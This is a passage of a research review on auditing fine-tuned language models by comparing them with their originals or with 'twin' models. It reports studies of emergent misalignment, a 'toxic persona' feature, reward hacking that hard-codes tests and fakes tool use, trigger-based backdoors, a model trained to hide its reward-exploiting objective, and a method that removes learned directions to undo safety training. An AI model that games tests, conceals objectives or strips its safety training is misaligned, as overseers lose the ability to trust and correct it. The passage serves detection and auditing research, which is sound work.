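| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
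|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the agent only has to identify the subject as cake baking. For a model trained on bad advice, it has to identify either the subject or the fact that the advice is bad. The 91% therefore measures how often the agent found out roughly what the fine-tuning was about, and is much weaker evidence of whether it could recognise harm. From the activation results alone, the agent noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six emergently misaligned models.

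Minder and colleagues suspect that δ is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the matching part from the earlier model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them, as one would expect if the model had been representing cakes even when the text wasn't about them.

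More varied training data should then weaken the traces, and it did. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced them considerably. With 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop. Chat training on many subjects left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret. The traces were so strong that the agent did about as well when the "before" model was the base model, even though δ then also included everything the chat training had changed. A method that succeeds on such models may fail on a commercial model trained on many things at once.

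Corrupted twins are usually trained on narrow data too, so δ may reflect only the subject of that data. Subtracting the activations of a matched control twin instead of the original model's should remove much of this effect, though Minder and colleagues did not try it.

### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues' OpenAI study of emergent misalignment comes closer to separating harm from subject matter. They wanted to explain why GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for ten quick ways to make money.

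Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as

activation ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ · vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any given token. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on text from its original training. A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without affecting the model's behavior, so they took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested them by steering. They added a multiple of vᵢ to the original model's activations at every token, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that made GPT-4o most misaligned. Subtracting the same features from fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

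The most powerful feature in these tests ranked only tenth by size of change, and another of the ten ranked 573rd. An auditor who looked only at the largest changes would have missed some important features.

Wang and colleagues call the tenth-ranked feature the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Several of the other features are active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did.

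This suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards it for sounding like someone who would give such advice, and that character has other bad habits too. Experiments with reinforcement learning fit this account. OpenAI's o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though the reward was only a number and gave the model no example of a bad character to imitate. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

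*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more geometric explanation by Minegishi and colleagues. A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one feature partly strengthens its neighbours. Minegishi and colleagues found that data that caused misalignment involved features closer to harmful ones. Removing the half of a mixed training set that lay closest to toxic features cut misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a larger reduction than removing the same number of examples at random. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since a persona could be one of the neighbouring features.

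Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned other copies on correct answers to the same questions, which gave them something close to matched control twins. Those copies did not become misaligned. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, which a feature for cars or medicine could not have done. But the separation was perfect partly because the researchers had chosen the feature for its behaviour in many of the same models.

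When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona was already substantially more active, but the standard test, which samples answers to 44 prompts, still found no misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. In this experiment, the internal comparison therefore gave a warning at a level of bad data where the test did not.

The researchers also tested the toxic persona feature on reward hacking. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that altered, skipped or hard-coded tests, and a control copy on answers that did not. Neither copy showed misalignment on the standard evaluation, but the hacking copy was more likely to pretend it had used a tool, remove safety checks and invent facts. The feature was more active in the hacking copy than in the control, though less active than in models trained on bad advice.

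A new search on prompts from those three tests found a "deception" feature, active when one character lies to another, and a feature for descriptions of crimes. Adding either one to the original GPT-4o made all three kinds of misconduct more common. The work is preliminary, and the researchers already knew which misconduct to look for.

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a fairly easy audit for similar reasons. They knew the fault, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short. The search still worked without the test prompts. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. Someone would still have had to read those 100 and recognise which were worrying.

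### One dictionary for two models

An autoencoder trained on the original model may have no feature for something that only the fine-tuned model represents. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features from both models. Let a be the original model's activation on some token and b the fine-tuned model's. The crosscoder computes

z = largest entries of ½(E_before · a + E_after · b)

â = W_before · z

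b̂ = W_after · z

The matrices E turn activations into features, and the matrices W turn features back into activations. Both models share the list of active features z, but each has its own W. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + a penalty or limit that keeps few features active

Feature i therefore has two directions, one in each W, and their lengths show which model uses it. For the fine-tuned model,

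share = length in W_after / (length in W_before + length in W_after)

A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. A share near 1 suggests that fine-tuning introduced it.

The crosscoder's loss can itself create features that look exclusive to one model. Shi and colleagues explain how this happened in an early version, which penalized each active feature by the summed lengths of its two directions, one per model. If both lengths are 1, a shared feature has a penalty of 2, and so do two separate copies, one in each model. The loss therefore doesn't favor keeping the concept in one feature, and an auditor may mistake one of the copies for something new. If the penalty is instead the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared feature's penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41, while the total for the two copies stays at 2. In one experiment, this change left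 no exclusive features.

The size of the dictionary also affects how often exclusive features are active. In a small dictionary, an exclusive feature must be active more often than a shared one to be included, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In a toy model with 700 true factors, a dictionary of 1,024 features reproduced this difference in activity, but the difference disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

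Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, and limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing them may still leave some features wrongly identified as exclusive to one model. They advise treating a feature's apparent exclusivity as a hypothesis to test further.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tackle the opposite problem, in which the crosscoder misses a real change. Narrow fine-tuning shifts activations only slightly. If the squared length of a typical activation is 100 and that of the change is 1, a crosscoder can ignore the change and still rebuild almost everything. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a term for the difference itself:

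‖(b − a) − (W_after − W_before) · z_Δ‖²

This method aims to capture only the difference between the two models. It reserves 20% of the features for what the models share and leaves them out of z_Δ, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. Each model also answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models then process all the answers, which makes small differences more visible.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms: six trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice, two on false facts, one on a word-guessing game and one on numbers that instil a love of cats. For each, they took the three features whose lengths were most unequal between the two models, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six,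 and two ordinary crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

Delta-Crosscoder's advantage over simple averaging is less clear. It scored about as well as Minder and colleagues' averaging method on bad advice and false facts, equalled it on the guessing game and did worse on the cat-loving model. These are modest results for a method that requires training a dictionary on about 200 million tokens. But the agent using averaging could question the models, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only fixed examples.

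The dictionary also separates changes that an average would mix together. In the models trained on bad advice, Kassem and colleagues found one feature for harmful behaviour and another for refusals. Adding the refusal feature made a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones.

There is little evidence on how often the method raises false alarms. When Kassem and colleagues gave it two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every share stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, as expected. That test is easy to pass because b − a is zero for identical copies. A harder test would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, which should produce lopsided features that don't reflect any harm. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0% across the ten organisms, but it defines a false positive as a case where a method finds no useful feature,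 which is a miss.

### Watching the directions that training changed

All these methods depend on the text the tester chooses. A random sample of web pages is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so the trigger's effect on the activations may never appear, even though the backdoor has changed the weights.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use that change to monitor a model while people are using it. For each of two matrices in every layer, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into simple parts in order of size:

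ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

For an input a, the fine-tuned matrix's output differs from the original's by

ΔW · a = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning pushes the output, and a larger σᵢ means a stronger push. The method, WeightWatch, keeps the top 20 directions per matrix, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. It measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values in normal use. If the similarity to one direction has stayed between −0.12 and 0.15 in ordinary chats (invented numbers) and a token then scores 0.40, WeightWatch flags the chat and widens the range.

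False alarms become rarer with use. After n − 1 ordinary chats, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit is about 1% after 256,000 chats and 0.26% after a million, if people keep using the model in the same way.

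Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger.

| Training method | Kind of trigger | Triggered chats flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four kinds | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Several triggers in one model | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
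| Full fine-tuning | Two kinds | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several triggers in one model | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One kind | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The detection rate of 93% to 100% in the paper's summary leaves out the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the second row's result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats and so had already widened the normal ranges. The method did much better with other trigger words. An attacker could exploit this by choosing common words, although ordinary chats would also trigger such a backdoor by accident, which might expose it.

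On the five models with poisoned RLHF, a simpler detector that measured only the distance between the two models' activations caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on each, so the direction of the change carried information beyond its size.

WeightWatch detects whatever fine-tuning changed most, harmful or not. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied it to models whose developers had trained them to forget something. It flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of answers on harmful topics in another, but only 36% of those on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. Removing the flagged directions from the activations could undo the forgetting, so the tool can also help someone reverse safety training. In the model trained against harmful topics, removing them and adding a short prompt prefix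 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%.

The same directions can support a general audit. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public models and had GPT-5.1 describe the chats that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The descriptions suggested that Qwen 2.5 7B had learned to use emoji, and it did use them in 25 of 50 suitable answers, compared with 13 for OLMo and 3 for Llama. But this kind of audit again depends on the text, so if none of the million chats contains the trigger, no description will mention the backdoor.

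### Are the internals worth the trouble?

Outside testers can't use any of these methods on closed models. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied how much a tester can learn from answers alone. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and compared two ways of finding patterns in them. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the answers, and the tester looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

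The researchers checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. Its frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge sees the behaviour more in one model's answer than in the other's, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the predicted model shows it more. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the claim that it gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts).

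The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model's descriptions were more useful to a human reader. They described the fine-tuned Qwen as giving unethical or dangerous advice, whereas the autoencoder's version described connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers had shrunk, from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Another method, which searched for the tokens where the two models' probabilities differed most, found mainly formatting.

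Both methods failed on a Gemma model that its developers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both detected shorter, less detailed answers and occasional breakdowns, and the language-model method also detected factual errors. These were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues reexamined the answers and found that the model had never stated its assumption about the user, and that few of the prompts gave it a reason to.

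The study shows that an autoencoder adds little as a way of reading answers. It doesn't show that internals are useless, because neither method used the internals of the models being compared. The autoencoder belonged to the reader model, which received only finished text.

In a more direct comparison, Minder and colleagues' agents succeeded 91% of the time with access to internals and 39% without it. But the models they studied were narrowly trained, and the advantage faded once ordinary text made up half of the training data. The stronger case for internals comes from faults that the available answers don't show, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger or a toxic persona that becomes active before any misconduct appears. The Gemma model's assumption could be another such fault. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

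## Does the comparison work when nobody knows what is wrong?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted the fault themselves and chose tests to suit it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know what fault to test for. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) simulated the auditor's position with a game. A red team prepared two models that performed about equally well on ordinary tasks, one with a hidden fault. With few or no hints, a blue team had to work out which model was harmful and what was wrong with it. Two of the six rounds used image classifiers and four used language models.

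### Picking the harmful image classifier

For the first round, the red team put a small red triangle on 20% of one classifier's training images and labelled them all as trucks. The resulting model labelled about 90% of images with a triangle as trucks. Its accuracy on ordinary images differed from the clean classifier's by 0.4% on average. The blue team tried five methods on many such pairs.

| Method | Which classifier the blue team named as harmful | Correct |
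|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the images | The one whose accuracy fell less like a known clean classifier's | 58% |
| MELBO, which finds the internal changes that most affect the output | The one whose changes looked less like a known clean classifier's | 43% |
| Crosscoder | The one whose exclusive features had more effect on the "truck" score | 9 of 15 |
| Integrated gradients, which divide a prediction among the pixels | The one with the larger and more variable average error | 11 of 15 |
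| Adversarial attack | The one that was easier to push towards a wrong label | 82% |
| Adversarial attack, "truck" as the only target | The same | 100% |

Guessing would get at least 9 of 15 right about 30% of the time, and at least 11 of 15 about 6% of the time. The comparison was also harder for the crosscoder because the two classifiers' activations had little in common. The red team had trained the classifiers separately from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned copy and its original start from the same weights.

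The adversarial attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most favours a chosen wrong label. A score of 82% on 50 pairs is far better than chance. The hint in the last row was that trucks made up 28% of the faulty classifier's training labels, compared with 10% of the clean one's.

That imbalance could also explain the perfect score. A classifier trained on almost three times as many trucks may be easier to push towards "truck" even if it has no backdoor. A classifier trained on the same excess of trucks, but without a backdoor, would have been a good control. The altered images showed no sign of a triangle, so the attack identified the faulty classifier without revealing its trigger.

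In the second round, the red team made one classifier resistant to adversarial attacks and left the other, the "harmful" one, unchanged. The same attack correctly identified the "harmful" classifier, but the red team had made the two differ in exactly what the attack measures.

### Language models and accidental clues

Few of these methods had an obvious equivalent for text. In the third round, the two language models were copies of the same small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, with different hidden instructions. One set contained an invented user's personal details and told the model to use them without admitting it.

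The blue team solved this round without hints. It asked the model to repeat "hello" endlessly, and the model eventually greeted "Daniel" and mentioned Austin, his home city. The team then wrote the opening of the model's reply, as if the model were listing its instructions in a private scratchpad. One of ten replies gave the full instructions, and nearly all did after a small change to the opening. The blue team saved only the faulty model's replies, and this attack would have worked without a second model.

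For the fourth round, the red team fine-tuned one copy to recommend invented cures for incurable diseases. The blue team identified that copy immediately because it contained LoRA adapter layers and the other didn't, but harmless LoRA fine-tuning would have added the same layers.

The team could not work out what the faulty copy had learned. It compared the models' log-odds for right and wrong answers on two standard benchmarks, a calculation close to D, and found only a slight lean towards wrong answers. It also weakened the adapter in steps but found no pattern. After a hint to ask for a story about a girl with cancer, the team found that the faulty copy almost always let the patient recover. This was a side effect of the training, but the team did not discover the false cures from it.

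In the fifth round, the red team trained the last two layers directly instead of using adapters, this time to promote Tide, a detergent. This still left an accidental clue, because the faulty copy gave unusually short answers. After a hint that one model might be influencing consumers, the blue team asked about companies and products. The faulty copy invented names such as "Tide-Computing", and further questions exposed the advertising. The crosscoders, gradients and other internal comparisons contributed almost nothing. One of the few crosscoder features the team could interpret responded to verbs in the passive voice.

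In the sixth round, the red team had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter from a copy of Llama 2 7B, and the blue team had a strong hint that one model lacked knowledge of certain literature. The blue team calculated how improbable 1,000 popular book titles were under the models. J.K. Rowling's name appeared seven times among the most improbable, more than any other author's. The logarithm of a ratio of two models' perplexities is D per token, up to its sign, so this is the basic comparison of twins. It worked because the team knew from the hint which texts to score.

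A difference in likelihood also doesn't show which model is at fault. Balappanawar and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as censorship in their main account of the round, but in their appendix they treat the model without that knowledge as the desirable one, because Harry Potter stands in for dangerous information that a developer might want to remove.

Some clues may have come from general damage to the faulty models. In the fourth and fifth rounds, the red team mainly checked that the two models gave similar answers and did not compare their benchmark scores.

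### An audit with one suspect model

Auditors rarely receive both a corrupted and a clean copy of a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a single suspect model and restricted what other models and data they could compare it with. The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Further training on invented documents had taught it that the reward models used in RLHF have 52 flaws, such as giving lower scores to answers that advise users to see a doctor.

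The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these flaws. It also began to exploit the other five more often, along with new flaws described in its prompt. This suggests that it had learned to get high scores from reward models in general. Finally, the researchers trained it to keep this secret. When questioned aggressively, it mentioned the flaws in 3% of its replies, compared with about 40% before the secrecy training.

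| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Autoencoder features, and answers with an opening written by the team | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Answers with an opening written by the team, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
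| 4 | The model's answers only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

The three successful teams all found some of the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they had received. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which autoencoder features became active. One of them was also active on the documents. This is weaker evidence that the autoencoder can reveal what is hidden in the model than it first seemed, because Marks and colleagues later gave the same sentence to a small, unrelated search model, and one of the documents came 20th in its results.

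Team 3 used nothing from inside the model, so access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights. Four teams are too few to be sure, and they differed in size and background. Only Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. After the game, the researchers briefly tried a form of model diffing that compares autoencoder features between stages of training. It didn't help, but they say they didn't study it enough to be confident.

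Real faults may be harder to find this way, because there may be no training documents that describe them. A model can also learn to hide its objective more thoroughly. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the model with the hidden objective using Llama 3.3 70B. Two ways of questioning had exposed the objective in about 1% and 11% of samples from the Claude model, but they almost never worked on the Llama model after it was trained to conceal the objective.

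Examining the model's internals revealed more than questioning it did. One feature in an autoencoder trained on the original Llama was active wherever the new model exploited a flaw. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and machine learning, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game to test whether an auditor would have understood it. Diff Mining also found traces of such flaws in a Llama model. Comparing a model that conceals its behavior with its original can therefore produce leads that questioning doesn't, although narrow fine-tuning may make these leads unrealistically easy to find.

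### Can one kind of corruption stand for another?

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model could still build a corrupted twin and hope that its bad behaviour is general enough to cover the unknown fault. Emergent misalignment gives some reason for this hope, but recent experiments suggest that the result depends a good deal on the training set.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each copy 350 questions ten times each and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

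| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The copies trained on security and legal advice were about as harmful as those in the first row but always identified with the aligned AI. In another test, each copy saw one of its own answers beside an alternative and had to pick which it was more likely to write. The financial copy picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time, and the insecure-code copy did so 14% of the time.

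In a comparison of twins, two corrupted copies could therefore give the same text different values of D. A reply in which an AI describes itself as malicious would probably get a high D from the financial copy and a much lower one from the insecure-code copy. An auditor looking for a model that causes harm while describing itself as safe might do better with the insecure-code copy.

The copies were more alike internally. Simple classifiers trained to recognise harmful behaviour from one copy's activations also worked on the others, which suggests they represent harm similarly. The activations encoded a copy's assessment of itself almost independently of its behaviour. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a corrupted twin's activations may be a better guide to other corrupted copies than what it writes about itself.

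The strength of the corruption varies too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 and scored the most harmful of ten answers to each question from 0 to 1. The original models averaged 0.07. Training on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions raised this to 0.71, while training on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised it to only 0.39. A tester couldn't have predicted this difference from how dangerous each dataset looks.

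Individual examples within a dataset also differ in their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They estimated each example's influence by checking whether learning from it would push the model's weights towards misaligned answers. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

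| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Removing bad advice could thus make the model worse. The choice of examples mattered even more in small datasets. Training on one 5% of the data produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while training on another 5% produced 20%. Part of the reason may be that the model learns some examples less well, since training on the least influential fifth of the data also left it giving less bad advice about careers.

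How harmful a training example looks is a poor guide to its influence on the model. WildGuard, a harmful-content classifier, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly in a mixture of the two, with an AUROC of 0.9998. The influence estimates separated them less well, with an AUROC of 0.917, yet filtering by them changed the model's misalignment at least as much. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a dataset that strongly corrupts one model may corrupt another less. Paulo and colleagues measured misalignment by retraining and testing, and anyone building a corrupted twin would need to test it the same way.

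### Is the clean twin clean?

A tester who fine-tunes a clean twin will usually screen its training data for harmful content. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that this screening can miss dangerous data. They built a dataset of harmless instructions and answers meant to weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and a safety classifier flagged none of it. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

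| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Examples flagged as harmful | Average score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.6% | 1.13 |
| Harmless data designed to weaken refusals | 0.0% | 2.82 |
| Openly harmful data | 100% | 4.64 |

Two other models showed the same pattern. The Llama model refused 3.0% of ordinary instructions before the training and 3.5% after, so a check on everyday requests would not have caught the problem either. Ordinary data did little damage, so this is mainly a danger when someone else supplies the data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

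A fault can also arise without anyone intending it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on advice that is good in its own setting. The advice in one dataset was to choose farm animals by sex for breeding, and in another it was to keep and share research data. They then asked the models about similar decisions where the same advice would be wrong, such as choosing between job applicants or handling an app's user data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

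The researchers deliberately structured the test questions like the training questions. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A milder version appeared with 391 examples from Dolly, an existing public dataset. Training on questions that involved choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid, made the models' answers about groups of people less fair than training on random Dolly examples did.

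General safety tests would probably miss this fault. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment at most 2% of the time. The internal directions linked to the three kinds of fault were nearly at right angles to one another, whereas directions from different datasets in earlier work on emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity above 0.8. So a corrupted twin made with bad medical advice probably would not help an auditor find a privacy fault like this one.

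Context confusion is a particular problem for matched control twins. Their harmless data could teach them a habit that is harmful in another setting, and the corrupted twin could learn the same habit from its own version of the data.

Repairing a corrupted model doesn't reliably produce a clean copy either. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their GPT-4.1 trivia models on correct answers, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43. Retraining the code models on secure code lowered it from 0.39 to 0.24. Both averages remained well above the original 0.07, though the largest trivia model fell to 0.18. The repaired trivia models rated their own misalignment at only 0.14 on average, so a tester who relied on those ratings would have underestimated how harmful the models still were.

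### Faults that both twins share

If both twins have the same fault, the comparison can't detect it. Suppose both come from an original model p₀, and the effects of training on log-probabilities simply add up. Let F(y) be the shared fault's effect on answer y, and H(y) the effect of the deliberate corruption:

log p+(y|x) = log p₀(y|x) + F(y) − log Z+(x)

log p−(y|x) = log p₀(y|x) + F(y) + H(y) − log Z−(x)

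The Z terms make each model's probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

D(y|x) = H(y) − log [Z−(x) / Z+(x)]

F(y) no longer appears, and the last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the shared fault does not affect how D ranks those answers.

For example, suppose a developer asks how long an app should store its users' locations. The original model recommends keeping them forever 1% of the time, and both twins do so 30% of the time because of context confusion, so D for that answer is log(0.30/0.30) = 0. Comparing either twin with the original model instead would give log(0.30/0.01) = 3.4.

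D can even be negative. The corrupted twin might give the bad answer only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for the clean twin, if its extra training has partly overwritten the habit. D is then log(0.15/0.30) = −0.69, which marks the bad answer as safer than average. Steering a third model with these twins, using the DExperts rule with α = 2, would multiply the bad answer's probability by four before rescaling.

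Keeping the original model as a third point of comparison helps only if the original lacks the fault. Bakman and colleagues' results include an example of each case. The harm term in the last column is the logarithm of the rate after training divided by the rate before.

| Model and test | Misaligned answers before training | After training | Harm term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, gender equality | 0.6% | 34.4% | 4.05 |
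| Llama-3.2-3B, physical safety | 25.8% | 31.4% | 0.20 |

After training, the two models gave misaligned answers about equally often. But the Llama model already had most of its fault before training, so comparing each model with its earlier version shows an alarming change in the other model and almost none in Llama. Adding another copy made from the same earlier version wouldn't help, because it would share the fault. A tester would have to judge the answers directly or compare the model with one that doesn't have the fault.

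Direct tests have to cover the right subject, so choosing them again requires some idea of what might be wrong. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably reduce the fault, but adding 50 good answers about privacy reduced it to roughly its original level.

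## When does the difference measure harm, and when only a change of distribution?

If the twins share a fault, the comparison misses real harm. A tester can also see harm where training changed only the style, topic, length or format of the model's output. D is the sum of a harm term and a nuisance term, and its value alone doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate them, the tester needs texts in which harm isn't correlated with style.

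### A two-by-two test

Let a style count as unusual if it is common in the corrupted twin's training data and rare in the clean twin's. A tester then needs four groups of text:

| | Ordinary style | Unusual style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Score must be high | Score should be high |
| Harmless | Score should be low | Score must be low |

Many experiments compare only harmful text in the unusual style with harmless text in the ordinary style. A detector of harm and a detector of style would both pass that test. They give different results only for harmful text in an ordinary style and harmless text in an unusual one:

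| Harmful, ordinary style | Harmless, unusual style | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The score follows harm |
| Low | High | The score follows style |
| High | High | Either harm or style raises the score, so it catches harm but also raises false alarms |
| Low | Low | The score needs harm and style together, or is too weak to detect either |

The tester has to repeat the test for each property that might matter, because a score can ignore length and still respond to topic.

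### Probes that learned the wrong pattern

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report results for all four cells in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a single model's activations, to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones.

One probe for Gemma-3-4b was trained on harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Its accuracy was 99.6% on other requests from the same two sources, but 29.5% and 34.2% on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes for larger models weren't consistently more accurate. With the same training data, a probe for Qwen2.5-14B reached 30.5% and 43.4%, but one for Llama-3.1-70B reached only 13.0% and 16.7%. A probe for Gemma-3-27b, trained on another set of harmful questions, flagged none of the HarmBench requests.

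To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form too. The table shows roughly how often the Gemma-3-4b probes flagged each kind of request. It combines results from probes trained on two harmful datasets, and the last cell also covers ordinary instructions from Dolly.

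| | Form of the harmful training requests | Another form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99% | 30–34% |
| Harmless | 76% | 15–17% |

These probes responded mostly to style. Changing the form of a request shifted their flagging rate by about 60 to 70 percentage points, while changing whether it was harmful shifted the rate by only 13 to 23. Dangerous-sounding words also misled the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing them, such as how to kill a Python process. Yet when the researchers asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, each classified at least 96.5% of every dataset correctly.

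The researchers also trained classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. On familiar data, these scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. A classifier could therefore do well on familiar data without detecting harm itself, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on word counts. The researchers didn't test these classifiers on unfamiliar data.

Comparing a probe with a word-counting classifier can also show that the probe has learned more than word counts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines how a small amount of fine-tuning damages a model's safety. Its word-counting classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of 72 comparisons.

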